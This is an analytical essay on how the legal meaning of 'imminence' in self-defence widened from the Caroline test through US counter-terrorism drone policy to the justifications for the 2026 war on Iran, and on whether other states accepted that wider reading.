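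Webster's test requires that an attack be so close that there is no time to deliberate, and that nothing short of force can stop it. The Nuremberg tribunal applied this test when it rejected Germany's plea of self-defence. Delegates to the Security Council cited it in 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was nearly ready to operate, and the Council condemned the raid unanimously. The US representative said the United States supported the condemnation because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Brian Finucane used to help draft the letters in which the US government explains its uses of force to the Council. His Just Security article *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes a further American objection to the raid, that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify force.

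### Terrorism and the 2002 strategy

American policy began to loosen in the 1980s. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of State, called for an "active defense" that would prevent terrorist attacks as well as answer them. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya, ten days after a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed an American soldier, and cited intelligence that Libya was planning more attacks. In 1998 Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, and he also spoke of further plots. Erakat reads Clinton's case as already having the three parts of the later doctrine: al-Qaeda had attacked before, meant to attack again and was able to.

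George W. Bush's administration made the change explicit in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. Lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as evidence of an imminent threat. The administration said the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who hid their weapons and struck without warning. The United States would act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This abandoned Webster's condition about time without a definite replacement. Schmidt and Trenta observe that the strategy used "preemption" (force against an attack about to come) and "prevention" (force against a danger that might develop) interchangeably, and conclude that Bush's officials never really worked out what imminence meant.

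Lawyers disagree about whether the United States ever adopted preventive self-defence as a legal position. Erakat treats the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an application of the strategy. According to Finucane, the United States has never adopted the theory, and it justified the invasion by Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution. The legal ground the United States formally invoked is better evidence of what it believed the law permitted than a strategy paper is.

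The first publicly known drone strike on a chosen individual did not depend on imminence either. In November 2002 a drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi in a moving car in Yemen. The United States considered him the mastermind of the attack on the warship USS Cole. Schmidt and Trenta recount that after a UN rapporteur objected, the US government replied that it was at war with al-Qaeda and could attack its members unless they had surrendered or were otherwise out of the fight. In a war, an enemy fighter's status makes him a target, even without evidence that he is about to attack. American officials have used both arguments ever since, sometimes in the same speech.

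### The definitions of 2011 to 2016

In a speech at Harvard in September 2011, John Brennan, Barack Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, suggested that a "more flexible understanding of 'imminence'" might be appropriate for terrorist groups. His reason was that al-Qaeda does not wear uniforms, carry its arms openly or mass troops at a border. He also claimed that a growing number of America's partners agreed. He limited the wider reading to terrorist groups but did not explain how to apply it.

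A Justice Department white paper that leaked in February 2013 widened the meaning of an imminent threat. It summarised a secret legal opinion on killing an American citizen abroad who is a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda. The paper said such a killing was lawful if an informed, high-level official had determined that the person posed an imminent threat, if capture was infeasible and if the operation respected the laws of war. An imminent threat did not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place "in the immediate future". The paper argued that al-Qaeda's leaders plotted continually and would attack regularly if they could. It added that the government might not know of every plot, so it could never be confident that none was about to succeed, and that it might have only a brief chance to strike. If a member had recently taken part in threatening activities, and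 there was no evidence that he had given them up, his role in al-Qaeda's campaign supported the conclusion that he was an imminent threat.

The white paper applied the word "imminent", which had previously described an attack, to a person, who could count as an imminent threat for months or years. Attorney General Eric Holder gave a public version of this standard in March 2012. He said officials consider the window of opportunity to act, the harm that missing it might cause, and the likelihood of preventing future disasters. In his account, they do not have to wait for "some theoretical end-stage of planning".

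Later in 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, who until the previous year had been the chief legal adviser of the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against non-state actors. He proposed that a state should judge imminence by all the relevant circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity"
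- how large it would probably be, and how much harm it would do if nobody prevented it
- the likelihood of other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

This list treats the timing and nature of the threat as one factor, and it doesn't set how much weight each factor should have. Bethlehem also accepted that a state need not know where an attack will happen or what form it will take, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one is imminent. This condition is stricter than the white paper's standard, which let missing information count in favour of a strike. The principles were Bethlehem's own proposal, although he had discussed the subject with legal advisers from several governments.

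Obama's May 2013 policy guidance covered strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It allowed lethal force only against someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and required near certainty that no civilians would die. These were policy rules that the administration considered stricter than the law required, and the president could waive them. The guidance never defined "continuing, imminent threat," and the two adjectives are hard to reconcile because an attack cannot remain about to happen for years. Kerry used the phrase again after the strike on Mansour.

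In 2016 the United States adopted Bethlehem's list of factors. Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, presented them in an April speech, and the administration's December report on the legal framework for using force repeated them. Egan added a rule that became important a decade later. Once a state has lawfully used force against an armed group after an actual or imminent attack, he said, it need not reassess imminence before every further action against that group, as long as hostilities have not ended.

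Schmidt and Trenta regard Obama's officials as the first to redefine "imminent" deliberately, while Erakat sees a steady shift since Reagan. Officials had wanted to strike earlier since the 1980s, but before 2011 they argued for it without setting out criteria that another lawyer could apply.

### One suspect under both tests

Suppose a bomb-maker lives in a valley that the local police cannot reach, in a country where the United States is not fighting a war. Two years ago he built a bomb that killed four American diplomats. He now trains recruits, and informants report that he wants to attack again, but nobody knows of a target or a date. A drone crew has watched him for five weeks. He will drive alone along an empty road on Tuesday, but he is at home with his family every other day.

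Under Webster's test the United States may not kill him. No attack is about to happen, and officials have had five weeks to deliberate. They may have little choice of means, given that the police cannot reach him, but they could still press the local government to act or go on watching. The factors of 2016 point mostly the other way:

| Factor | What officials know | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy | A skilled bomb-maker with no known date | Unclear |
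| Probability | One past attack and a reported wish to repeat it | Favours a strike |
| Continuing pattern | One bombing, and training that goes on now | Favours a strike |
| Likely scale | Four deaths last time, perhaps more next time | Favours a strike |
| Other opportunities | He is away from his family only on Tuesday | Strongly favours a strike |

A government lawyer could defend the strike on this record, though another could find the evidence of a coming attack too weak. The white paper would make the decision easier because, if the target counts as a senior leader, his recent activities and the lack of any sign that he has renounced them support a finding of imminence.

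Small changes to the facts show what each test measures. If informants learn that he will leave on Friday with a bomb for an embassy, and that nobody could trace him after that, the new test is easily met and Webster's is nearly met. If he quietly gives up and starts farming, he is no threat under Webster's test, but he may remain one under the white paper until somebody finds evidence that he has changed. If his family moves away, so that he is alone every night, Tuesday is no longer a rare opportunity, and the threat he poses becomes less "imminent" even though he is as dangerous as before.

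The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and alleged al-Qaeda operative in Yemen, illustrates Erakat's point that the new reading of imminence depends on the attacker's opportunity to strike rather than the threat the target poses. Obama authorised the killing in April 2010, and a missile killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. According to a press account that Erakat cites, about a hundred security officials met weekly to discuss possible targets, and approving a name could take five or six sessions. Officials therefore had time to deliberate, although the older standard of imminence required a threat that left no time to do so.

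### What the drones contributed

Drones made the new reading practical to apply. A crew that can watch a person for weeks can choose when to strike, which gives a phrase like "window of opportunity" an operational meaning. *Drones and the International Rule of Law* (Brooks, 2013) adds that drones cost less than comparable manned aircraft, pose no immediate risk to American lives and reduce the chance of killing the wrong person. Drones improved greatly just as the United States began to want cheap, low-risk ways of using force across borders. By Erakat's figures, Obama oversaw 53 drone strikes in his first year, more than Bush had in eight years.

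Repeated strikes also made it unclear whether the law should assess each strike or the whole campaign. If each strike is a separate use of force, each must be justified by its own imminent threat, but if the strikes form one long campaign, the justification for starting it might cover them all. Brooks finds it extraordinarily difficult to decide between these descriptions. The phrase "continuing, imminent threat" makes the decision seem unnecessary because it implies that separate strikes all respond to a single, unending threat.

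The doctrine came from counter-terrorism policy. Shultz and the 2002 strategy had argued for early force before drone strikes became routine, and the white paper's three conditions do not depend on the weapon used. When Brennan cited technology as a reason for change, he meant the terrorist groups' technology. American forces also applied the wide reading without drones when they killed Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhan, a suspect in the 1998 embassy bombings, in Somalia in 2009. They had watched him for what an official called a "long, long time" and waited until he was away from civilians.

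Persistent surveillance is in some ways a reason not to strike early. Intelligence services in 2001 could plausibly say they would see no sign of an attack until it came, but a drone crew that follows a man all day has a fair chance of noticing when he sets out with a bomb. Drones therefore weakened one reason for the flexible test of imminence, but they also made it much easier to carry out strikes under that test.

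### Why a terrorist threat might need a different test

The argument for the wider reading is that Webster's rule exists to keep force as a last resort. When an army gathers at a border, the last chance to stop it comes shortly before it crosses, so closeness in time is a good sign that force has become necessary. Against a hidden group, the last chance may come much earlier. Suppose six attackers are meeting tonight in a house that no police force can reach. Tomorrow they will scatter to six cities, and in six weeks they will attack. A state that had to wait until the attack was hours away would be too late to stop it. On this argument, the wider reading keeps Webster's condition that there be "no choice of means" and drops only the requirement that the attack be close in time, which is an unreliable test of that condition.

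This view has support outside the US government. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts rejected a test based only on how soon an attack would come. They looked instead to the "last feasible window of opportunity" for a state to defend itself. Even Brooks, a critic of the white paper, concedes that the United States is "not wholly wrong" to find the traditional definitions inadequate for present threats.

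But the argument does not justify everything the United States claimed. The six attackers have a plan and a date, and there is good reason to believe that tonight is the last chance to stop them. The white paper requires none of these conditions. It moves from "we might not get another chance to stop this attack" to "we might not know about an attack", and only the first shows a need to strike early.

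Brooks's main objection is that the white paper appears to "construe lack of knowledge of a future attack as the justification" for force, when a state used to need concrete knowledge of a coming attack. The other limits on self-defence then stop working too, because an official who knows nothing about a future attack cannot judge whether killing is necessary to prevent it or how much force would be proportionate. The official will tend to compare every strike with the worst case imaginable. The claimed right to strike where a government is "unwilling or unable" to act also becomes circular. If Pakistan refuses permission because it disagrees about how dangerous someone is, its refusal counts as proof that it is unwilling.

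Brooks thinks this kind of redefinition may harm the law more than an open breach. States can recognise a breach and reaffirm the rule, as the International Court of Justice expected in *Nicaragua*. If they no longer agree on what "imminent" means, they cannot agree on whether a breach has happened. But Brooks does not condemn the strikes outright, because the Security Council's paralysis was a real problem and the dispute might eventually push states to develop better rules.

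Erakat is more concerned with who can check the claim. Other governments can see an army mobilise, but they cannot see the intelligence behind a judgment about one person's intentions. When relatives and civil liberties groups sued over al-Awlaki, the administration invoked state secrets to have the case dismissed. Erakat argues that a right is no longer a legal limit if only its holder can assess it. Secrecy is also a problem under the old test, since evidence of an attack planned for tomorrow can be just as sensitive. But governments can disclose evidence later, as Reagan did after bombing Libya. Outsiders have a greater need to see that evidence the more a test depends on probability and intent.

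The killing of Baitullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, shows how the United States could stretch the standard for an imminent threat. CIA officials at first resisted targeting him because his group mainly threatened Pakistan. But Pakistan wanted him dead, and the United States needed its tacit approval for other strikes. Obama then declared Mehsud a threat to American personnel in Pakistan, and a drone killed him in August 2009. Erakat proposes that the Security Council, or a new body under it, review such claims. Failing that, Erakat would have states keep the traditional law of self-defence and justify counter-terrorism strikes as exceptions based on necessity.

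### Imminence in the 2026 war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) puts the opening assault at close to nine hundred strikes in twelve hours. Both countries had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Obama's lawyers had developed the flexible test for use against individuals and armed groups. American officials now had to justify a war against a state, and they gave several justifications in two months.

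Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said on 2 March that the United States had struck first because it expected Israel to attack Iran and knew that the Iranians "would immediately come after us". His claim had a traditional form, since he described a specific attack that would follow at once. But that attack would have been a response to one that the United States was helping to plan.

Eliav Lieblich, in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026), tests the claim with a hypothetical about three people. Isabella threatens to attack Ira, and Ira threatens to shoot Usa if Isabella does. If the three are otherwise unconnected, Usa might in theory be allowed to stop Ira first, although she would be guessing both that Isabella will attack and that Ira will carry out his threat. If Usa is working with Isabella, the argument fails, because Usa can avoid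 the danger by ending her part in the attack and must use any influence she has over Isabella. The United States and Israel had planned their operation together for months, so on Lieblich's account the United States could not treat Iran's expected retaliation as a separate threat. Donald Trump contradicted Rubio within hours.

D'Alessandra (2026) reports in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that Rubio later withdrew the claim. D'Alessandra also doubts that protecting Americans was the main aim, because the State Department did not tell US citizens to leave the region until four days after the strikes began.

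The United States took a broader approach in the Article 51 letter it sent to the Security Council on 10 March. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, invoked both the defence of the United States and the collective self-defence of Israel. He described the strikes as part of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and argued that any assessment of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of malign foreign and domestic conduct", with examples going back to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Finucane replies that past attacks do not create a permanent right to respond. The United States settled the hostage crisis by agreement and did not rely on the events of 1979 even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988. A week after the letter, the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

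D'Alessandra distinguishes temporal imminence, where an attack is on its way, from contextual imminence, where a state has its last chance to prevent one. The United States and Israel seemed to rely on contextual imminence in June 2025, when they said that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. Experts disagreed about whether the facts supported that argument. D'Alessandra finds no public evidence of either kind of imminence in 2026. She quotes the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who point out that the 2025 strikes had set the nuclear programme back. This weakened the contextual case for new strikes.

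### An armed conflict already under way

On 21 April, Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published the fullest American justification, the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). In it he wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". His argument had three steps:

1. Years of attacks by Iran and the militias it supports had given the United States and Israel a right of self-defence, and had put both in an armed conflict with Iran by June 2025 at the latest.
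2. That conflict had not ended. It would end only when a lasting close of hostilities made new fighting unlikely, and the ceasefire of June 2025 was a pause for talks.
3. In a continuing conflict, a state does not have to reassess imminence, necessity or proportionality before it resumes operations.

Rubinstein based the third step on Egan's 2016 rule on armed groups, declaring that it applied equally to states. He also argued that the strikes would satisfy necessity and proportionality if those tests did apply.

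The statement also had a domestic use. It appeared days before a 1 May deadline for Trump to obtain approval for the war, according to Lewis and Zengerle's *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades* (2026). The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) reported that the State Department posted the statement on its website but did not send it to the media.

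Finucane disputes each step in his second critique, Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). Trump had announced an "Official END" to the 2025 war, and in October 2025 the State Department had listed it among the conflicts he had ended. More fundamentally, he thinks Rubinstein confuses the law on starting a war with the law on fighting one. The capture of a single soldier can create an armed conflict, so the existence of a conflict cannot by itself give either side a right to attack. Russia was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine when it invaded in February 2022, and nobody thinks that made the invasion lawful.

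Egan's words do not support such a broad claim either. He was referring to a state that had already lawfully used force against a particular armed group. His rule exempted later strikes only from a new finding of imminence, and he also said in 2016 that force in self-defence must be necessary to address the threat that gave rise to the right. The 2016 report stated that necessity and proportionality still limit force in an ongoing conflict when that force could affect the rights of other states. Finucane's argument is stronger on this point because the American government's own text contradicts Rubinstein's use of Egan's words.

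### The lawyers who defend the strikes

*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, the most detailed defence of the war by a lawyer outside government, relies partly on the same continuing conflict. It cites the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argue that once an attack triggers the right of self-defence, a state may keep fighting until the enemy has lost the will or the ability to attack. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior lawyer, also sees the 2026 campaign as part of an existing war.

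These writers can point to a real legal uncertainty, because there is no settled rule on when a conflict between states ends. Iranian-backed militias also attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early 2024, and some lawyers accept that a series of small attacks can add up to an armed attack. But the militias' attacks count against Iran only if it is legally responsible for them. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that arming and supplying a group does not amount to an armed attack, a limit the United States has never accepted.

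The same article also argues that Iran did pose an imminent threat by the 2016 factors, a case Rubinstein set aside. A nuclear attack would be catastrophic, and before the June 2025 strikes Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whose location inspectors could no longer confirm. Rubio had warned that within about eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it. Iran's air defences were weak after losing more than 70 systems and radars in 2025, so the strikes would never again be as safe or precise. This reasoning treats the target's vulnerability as evidence that its attack is imminent, as in the example of the bomb-maker on the empty road. The article also justifies the strikes by citing the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters, but this is unrelated to imminence, and most states reject humanitarian intervention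 without the Security Council's approval.

### Extension or bypass

Rubio's claim did not need the drone-era reading of imminence, because he described retaliation that would come at once. Waltz's letter took that reading much further by applying "continuing pattern", which had once meant the recent activities of an al-Qaeda leader, to 47 years of a state's conduct. Bethlehem had written his principles for threats from non-state actors. The usual reason for flexibility is that terrorists give no visible warning, and this applies less well to a country with known bases and a standing army. Defenders answer that a state can also hide a nuclear programme.

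Rubinstein's statement bypasses imminence with an argument that the drone campaigns had made available. Since the Yemen strike of 2002, American officials had been able to invoke an armed conflict when a threat was hard to call imminent, and Egan's rule was meant for that kind of long campaign against a group. Rubinstein also kept the flexible test of imminence as a fallback, arguing in a footnote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack might come before a hostile state has the weapon. This is very close to the claim that the United States rejected when Israel made it in 1981.

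The choice of argument affects how the war could change the law. The April statement supports the wide reading less than the March letter does, because a state that expressly declines to rely on imminence gives little evidence of what it thinks the word means. But if other states accepted Rubinstein's theory, imminence would matter only at the start of a conflict, and the attacking state could decide for itself whether that conflict had ended.

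A ceasefire began on 8 April, and the two presidents signed a memorandum in June. On 7 July Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran that night. Under Rubinstein's reasoning, the bombing needed no new justification because the same conflict had resumed. Khachatryan argues that the ceasefire had ended the earlier attack for the purposes of Article 51. On this view, the United States could not use force again without a new armed attack, and a breach of the ceasefire did not count as one.

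## Whether other states accepted the wider reading of self-defence

The United States can propose a wider meaning of self-defence, but it becomes law only if other states accept it. When John Brennan called for a more flexible understanding of imminence in 2011, he said the United States was finding "increasing recognition" for it abroad. Scholars who have since checked this claim are divided. Some see an emerging consensus among the states that own armed drones, while others see a position that three or four governments hold and that most of the world has rejected or never addressed. The record supports the second view on the legal question, because very few governments have stated the wider reading as law, although more have acted or talked as if they accepted it.

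### Eight countries compared

Schmidt and Trenta tested Brennan's claim on four American allies (Australia, France, Israel and the United Kingdom) and four other powers with drone programmes (Brazil, China, India and Russia). They took five markers from the Obama administration's statements and looked for them in each government's policies, military strategies and public remarks:

1. The state claims a right to use force before any attack has occurred and without authorisation from the Security Council.
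2. It considers the nature and immediacy of the threat.
3. It refers to a window of opportunity to act.
4. It considers the harm that missing this window would cause.
5. It considers whether acting now would probably head off future disasters.

They assume that a new meaning has taken hold once at least a third of states accept it, a threshold they borrow from Finnemore and Sikkink's work on norms. Support for a landmine ban, for example, grew quickly after about 60 states backed it. They also give extra weight to great powers and to states that use drones against terrorist groups.

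| Country | Main evidence | Schmidt and Trenta's finding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A 2015 drone strike in Syria and a 2017 speech by the Attorney General | Accepted in practice and as law |
| Australia | A 2017 lecture by the Attorney-General, and intelligence support for American strikes | Accepted in practice and as law |
| Israel | Decades of early strikes, and a 2006 Supreme Court judgment on targeted killing | Accepted in practice and as law |
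| France | Ministers' appeals to self-defence over Syria in 2015 | Accepted in practice and rhetoric, without a clear legal opinion |
| India | Ministers' defence of pre-emption, and strikes across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016 | Accepted in practice and rhetoric, without a clear legal opinion |
| Russia | A 2002 threat to strike Chechen fighters in Georgia, but also Vladimir Putin's criticism of American drone use | Some markers, no explicit support |
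| China | A 2006 defence paper that favours pre-emption, and a drone strike on a drug trafficker that officials considered but did not order | Some markers, no explicit support |
| Brazil | Criticism of American targeting at the UN in 2013 | Not accepted |

Schmidt and Trenta conclude that the evidence largely supports Brennan, although they accept that it is not enough to establish a new customary rule. Their evidence supports the second conclusion much better than the first. They find only four states, including the United States, that accept the wider reading as law, whereas a third of the UN's members would be about 64. Giving more weight to great powers does not resolve the question, because Schmidt and Trenta are inconsistent about Russia and China. They write at one point that both seem to have adopted some of the markers, and later that neither, as far as they know, has shown any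 of the relevant behaviour.

Some of their evidence also doesn't show how states interpret the right of self-defence. They treat Pakistan's first drone strike, in 2015, as following the American example, but Pakistan struck on its own soil, where a government does not need Article 51 to justify using force. Buying armed drones gives a state the means to carry out strikes but doesn't show that it believes the law allows them. India's 2016 strikes are better evidence, since they hit territory that Pakistan controls and Indian officials said the aim was to prevent attacks on Indian citizens.

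The wider reading of self-defence spread because governments copied the United States. Schmidt and Trenta cite three operations that states justified by pointing to American practice: Turkey's 2008 offensive in Iraq, Colombia's strike in Ecuador the same year, and Kenya's 2011 incursion into Somalia. Brazil, which has a strong drone industry but has not faced a comparable terrorist threat, did not change its position. This suggests that owning the technology was not enough to change a government's view of the law.

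### The killing of Reyaad Khan

Britain's change of position is the best documented. In January 2014 the barrister Jemima Stratford advised parliamentarians that the United Kingdom had not adopted the American version of anticipatory self-defence. On 21 August 2015 a British drone strike in the Syrian city of Raqqa killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State group, along with Ruhul Amin, another Briton. Britain was already bombing Islamic State in Iraq, but the House of Commons had excluded Syria when it approved that campaign.

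On 7 September, David Cameron, then Prime Minister, told the Commons about the strike and called it a "new departure". He said it was Britain's first strike in modern times with such an aircraft in a country where it was not involved in a war. Cameron said that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain and that nothing suggested he would leave Syria or give up his plans. He added that there was no government in the area to work with and no British troops to detain Khan.

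Britain's letter to the Security Council, dated the same day, added a second justification, the collective self-defence of Iraq, which Islamic State was attacking from Syria. This justification did not require a wider reading of imminence, because the attack on Iraq was already under way. Because Britain offered this familiar justification alongside the new one, the case is weaker evidence that it considered the new one sufficient.

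Ministers told an inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the *Caroline* test had become too narrow and that officials should ask whether they had reached the last window of opportunity to prevent an attack. In its May 2016 report, the committee concluded that the government had a policy of killing suspected attackers abroad, outside armed conflict, as a last resort. But it accepted the government's later explanation that the strike on Khan was part of the existing conflict with Islamic State, and that the only "new departure" was that ministers had acted before consulting the Commons. The committee criticised ministers for not saying clearly which body of law applied, warned against too flexible an idea of imminence and asked for criteria.

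Jeremy Wright, the Attorney General, publicly set out Britain's criteria for imminence in a speech on 11 January 2017. He adopted Daniel Bethlehem's factors and presented them as an interpretation of existing law. He told the *Guardian* that governments would "struggle" if they defined imminence by a test from the 1840s. Three months later, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported that it could not assess how ministers had decided that the threat from Khan amounted to an armed attack, because the government had withheld the primary material.

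Australia followed in April 2017, when its Attorney-General, George Brandis, said in a lecture that he agreed with Wright and that "imminence is not simply a question of timing". He also accepted Bethlehem's principles and said he did not consider the position controversial.

These two speeches are the strongest evidence of acceptance outside the United States, because the chief law officers of two governments publicly said what they thought the law permitted. But the speeches are not independent of each other. Bethlehem had discussed his principles with officials from a few governments, the United States adopted his factors, Wright cited both Bethlehem and the United States, and Brandis cited Wright. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told a British parliamentary group that these officials all came from powerful states and that Iraq, for example, was not included.

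### Protests, votes and silence

Claims of wider acceptance depend heavily on the silence of other governments. In *‘Targeted killing’ and the lack of acquiescence*, the political scientist Schweiger (2019) examined more than 900 debates in the UN Security Council and Human Rights Council for governments' responses to targeted killings by Israel and the United States. She distinguished between condemnation of a state's killings, general concern about armed drones, and silence.

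Most states condemned Israel's targeted killings. Britain, France, Germany and Spain were among the critics in March 2004, after Israel killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The United States had also called such killings "extrajudicial" before September 2001. Most governments were much more cautious about American strikes, raising concerns about armed drones without directly protesting against the United States. In a 2014 Security Council debate, for instance, Austria supported a call for drone attacks to comply fully with humanitarian and human rights law, without accusing any state of breaking it.

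Schweiger argues that other states' silence about American strikes was not consent. She finds that it does not meet the legal requirements for acquiescence. She adds that governments were responding to a far more powerful state, so the lack of protest may reflect political caution rather than a legal opinion.

Silence about the strikes is even harder to interpret because American officials invoked both self-defence and an armed conflict. A government that kept quiet might have accepted either argument, or only thought that the territorial state had agreed. The condemnations of Israel are also ambiguous, which weakens Schweiger's conclusion. Many of those killings took place in occupied territory, where other rules apply, so a state that condemned them did not necessarily reject a wider reading of Article 51.

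In March 2014 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted a resolution urging states to ensure that their use of armed drones complied with international law. The vote was 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions. Supporters included Argentina, Brazil, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Macedonia voted against. The American delegation objected that the Council was the wrong place to discuss a single weapon system.

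The vote is evidence that many governments wanted legal scrutiny of drone strikes, but it did not settle the meaning of imminence. A government could think every American strike lawful and still vote to ask states to obey the law. A vote against the text might reflect only the American objection to the forum.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states, provides direct evidence against the wider reading. In 2019 its ministers declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted", and they opposed the doctrine of pre-emptive attack. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, compares this declaration with the number of states that support the wider reading. By its count, only the United States, Britain and Australia had claimed a right to strike before an attack was close in time,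 and Israel probably joined them in 2025.

The count of 120 is an oversimplification, because the ministers did not discuss the last window of opportunity or Bethlehem's factors, and a joint declaration may not reflect what each member would say on its own. But the declaration seriously weakens the claim that states have agreed on a new reading, because a majority of the Charter's parties have said they do not want Article 51 reinterpreted at all.

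### Host states that are "unwilling or unable"

A strike on an armed group abroad also uses force on the territory of a state that may not have attacked anyone. The "unwilling or unable" test is meant to justify this by allowing a state defending itself against such a group to strike without the host government's consent if that government will not or cannot stop the threat. The United States used this argument in September 2014, when it told the Security Council that Syria could not or would not prevent Islamic State from using its territory for attacks.

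The test is separate from imminence and concerns whether a state may strike a militia inside another country. If a militia fires rockets across a border every day, the state under attack doesn't need a wider reading of imminence, because the attacks have begun, but it still has to justify bombing the country where the militia operates. If the militia has only discussed an attack next year, the state needs both arguments. States often needed both to justify drone strikes outside war zones, and Cameron needed both to explain the Khan strike.

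The International Court of Justice has read the right of self-defence narrowly. It rejected Uganda's claim that its operations in Congo were self-defence because the evidence did not show that Congo was responsible for the armed groups' attacks. Judge Rosalyn Higgins had objected to this approach in an earlier case, pointing out that Article 51 does not limit self-defence to armed attacks by states. Many lawyers now accept her point, especially since the attacks of September 2001 and the rise of Islamic State. But it does not settle when a state attacked by an armed group may strike the territory of the group's host state.

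In 2016, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks found that about ten states had expressly endorsed the test, including the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel and Turkey, and that a few had done so implicitly. A handful, including Syria and Venezuela, had objected. Chachko and Deeks also listed Russia as an express supporter because of its threat against Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002. Yet Schmidt and Trenta note that Russia backed away from the test when an American-led coalition used it in Syria. Russia's earlier support is therefore weak evidence of a shared rule.

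Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, argued in an article of the same year that states as a whole had not accepted the test and that it was hard to reconcile with the Charter. He has the stronger case on the numbers, since the ten states that expressly supported the test are about five per cent of UN members. Supporters can reply that few states ever face the problem and that few objected, but this again treats silence as agreement. The British government saw Security Council Resolution 2249 of November 2015 as implicit support for its view of self-defence. However, the resolution required the "all necessary measures" it called for against Islamic State to comply with international law, and it did not settle what the law allowed.

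### Why scholars reach opposite conclusions

India has been counted on both sides. Schmidt and Trenta place it among the states that have moved towards the American reading, because of its ministers' statements and its 2016 strikes. But India also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, so the Opinio Juris post includes it among the 120 states it counts as opponents. A lawyer looking for evidence of customary law would probably find India's record inconsistent, while a political scientist studying how governments think about terrorism may reasonably give more weight to the strikes.

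Schweiger therefore disagrees with Schmidt and Trenta partly because they ask different questions. Schmidt and Trenta study whether an interpretation is spreading, which they think powerful states influence most. Schweiger asks whether other governments legally consented, so a weak state's failure to protest has to be explained before it can count as consent. Both can be right if the reading spread among armed forces and ministers without most states legally agreeing to it. Theussen (2023), in *International law is dead, long live international law*, also looks at drone strikes by states other than the United States, and finds that reports of the rules' demise are overstated.

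Scholars also mean different things by the "wider reading". In 2022 Michael Schmitt wrote that a state could strike first in its last window of opportunity only if its enemy had the capability to attack and had decided to do so. He used this test to reject Russia's justification for invading Ukraine. In 2025, writing about Israel's strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, he thought it reasonable for the test to cover a capability that the enemy would probably acquire soon. A government that accepted the 2022 test did not thereby accept the looser one, but a survey based only on phrases such as "window of opportunity" would count it as supporting both.

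### How states reacted to the 2026 war on Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 raised a far larger claim of self-defence than any drone strike had. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours. Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, and neither endorsed nor condemned it, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Russia called it unprovoked aggression, and Pakistan's foreign minister condemned "unwarranted attacks", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Spain's prime minister rejected the "unilateral military action", as quoted in WBHM's *Here’s how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026). India asked for dialogue and respect for every state's sovereignty, according to VOV World (2026).

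Even the supportive statements did little to support the wider reading of self-defence, because agreement with the aim of a war is not *opinio juris*. The Canadian and Australian prime ministers backed the United States in preventing Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. They did not say that an Iranian attack was imminent, even though Australia had endorsed a flexible test of imminence nine years earlier.

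Some governments went further and separated their support from the law. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen collected their statements in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect". Maxime Prévot, the Belgian foreign minister, said the way the operation was conducted did not comply with the norms, but called it "justified for global security". Prévot's statement is evidence against the wider reading, because a government that calls an attack unlawful but justified is tolerating a breach rather than accepting a new interpretation.

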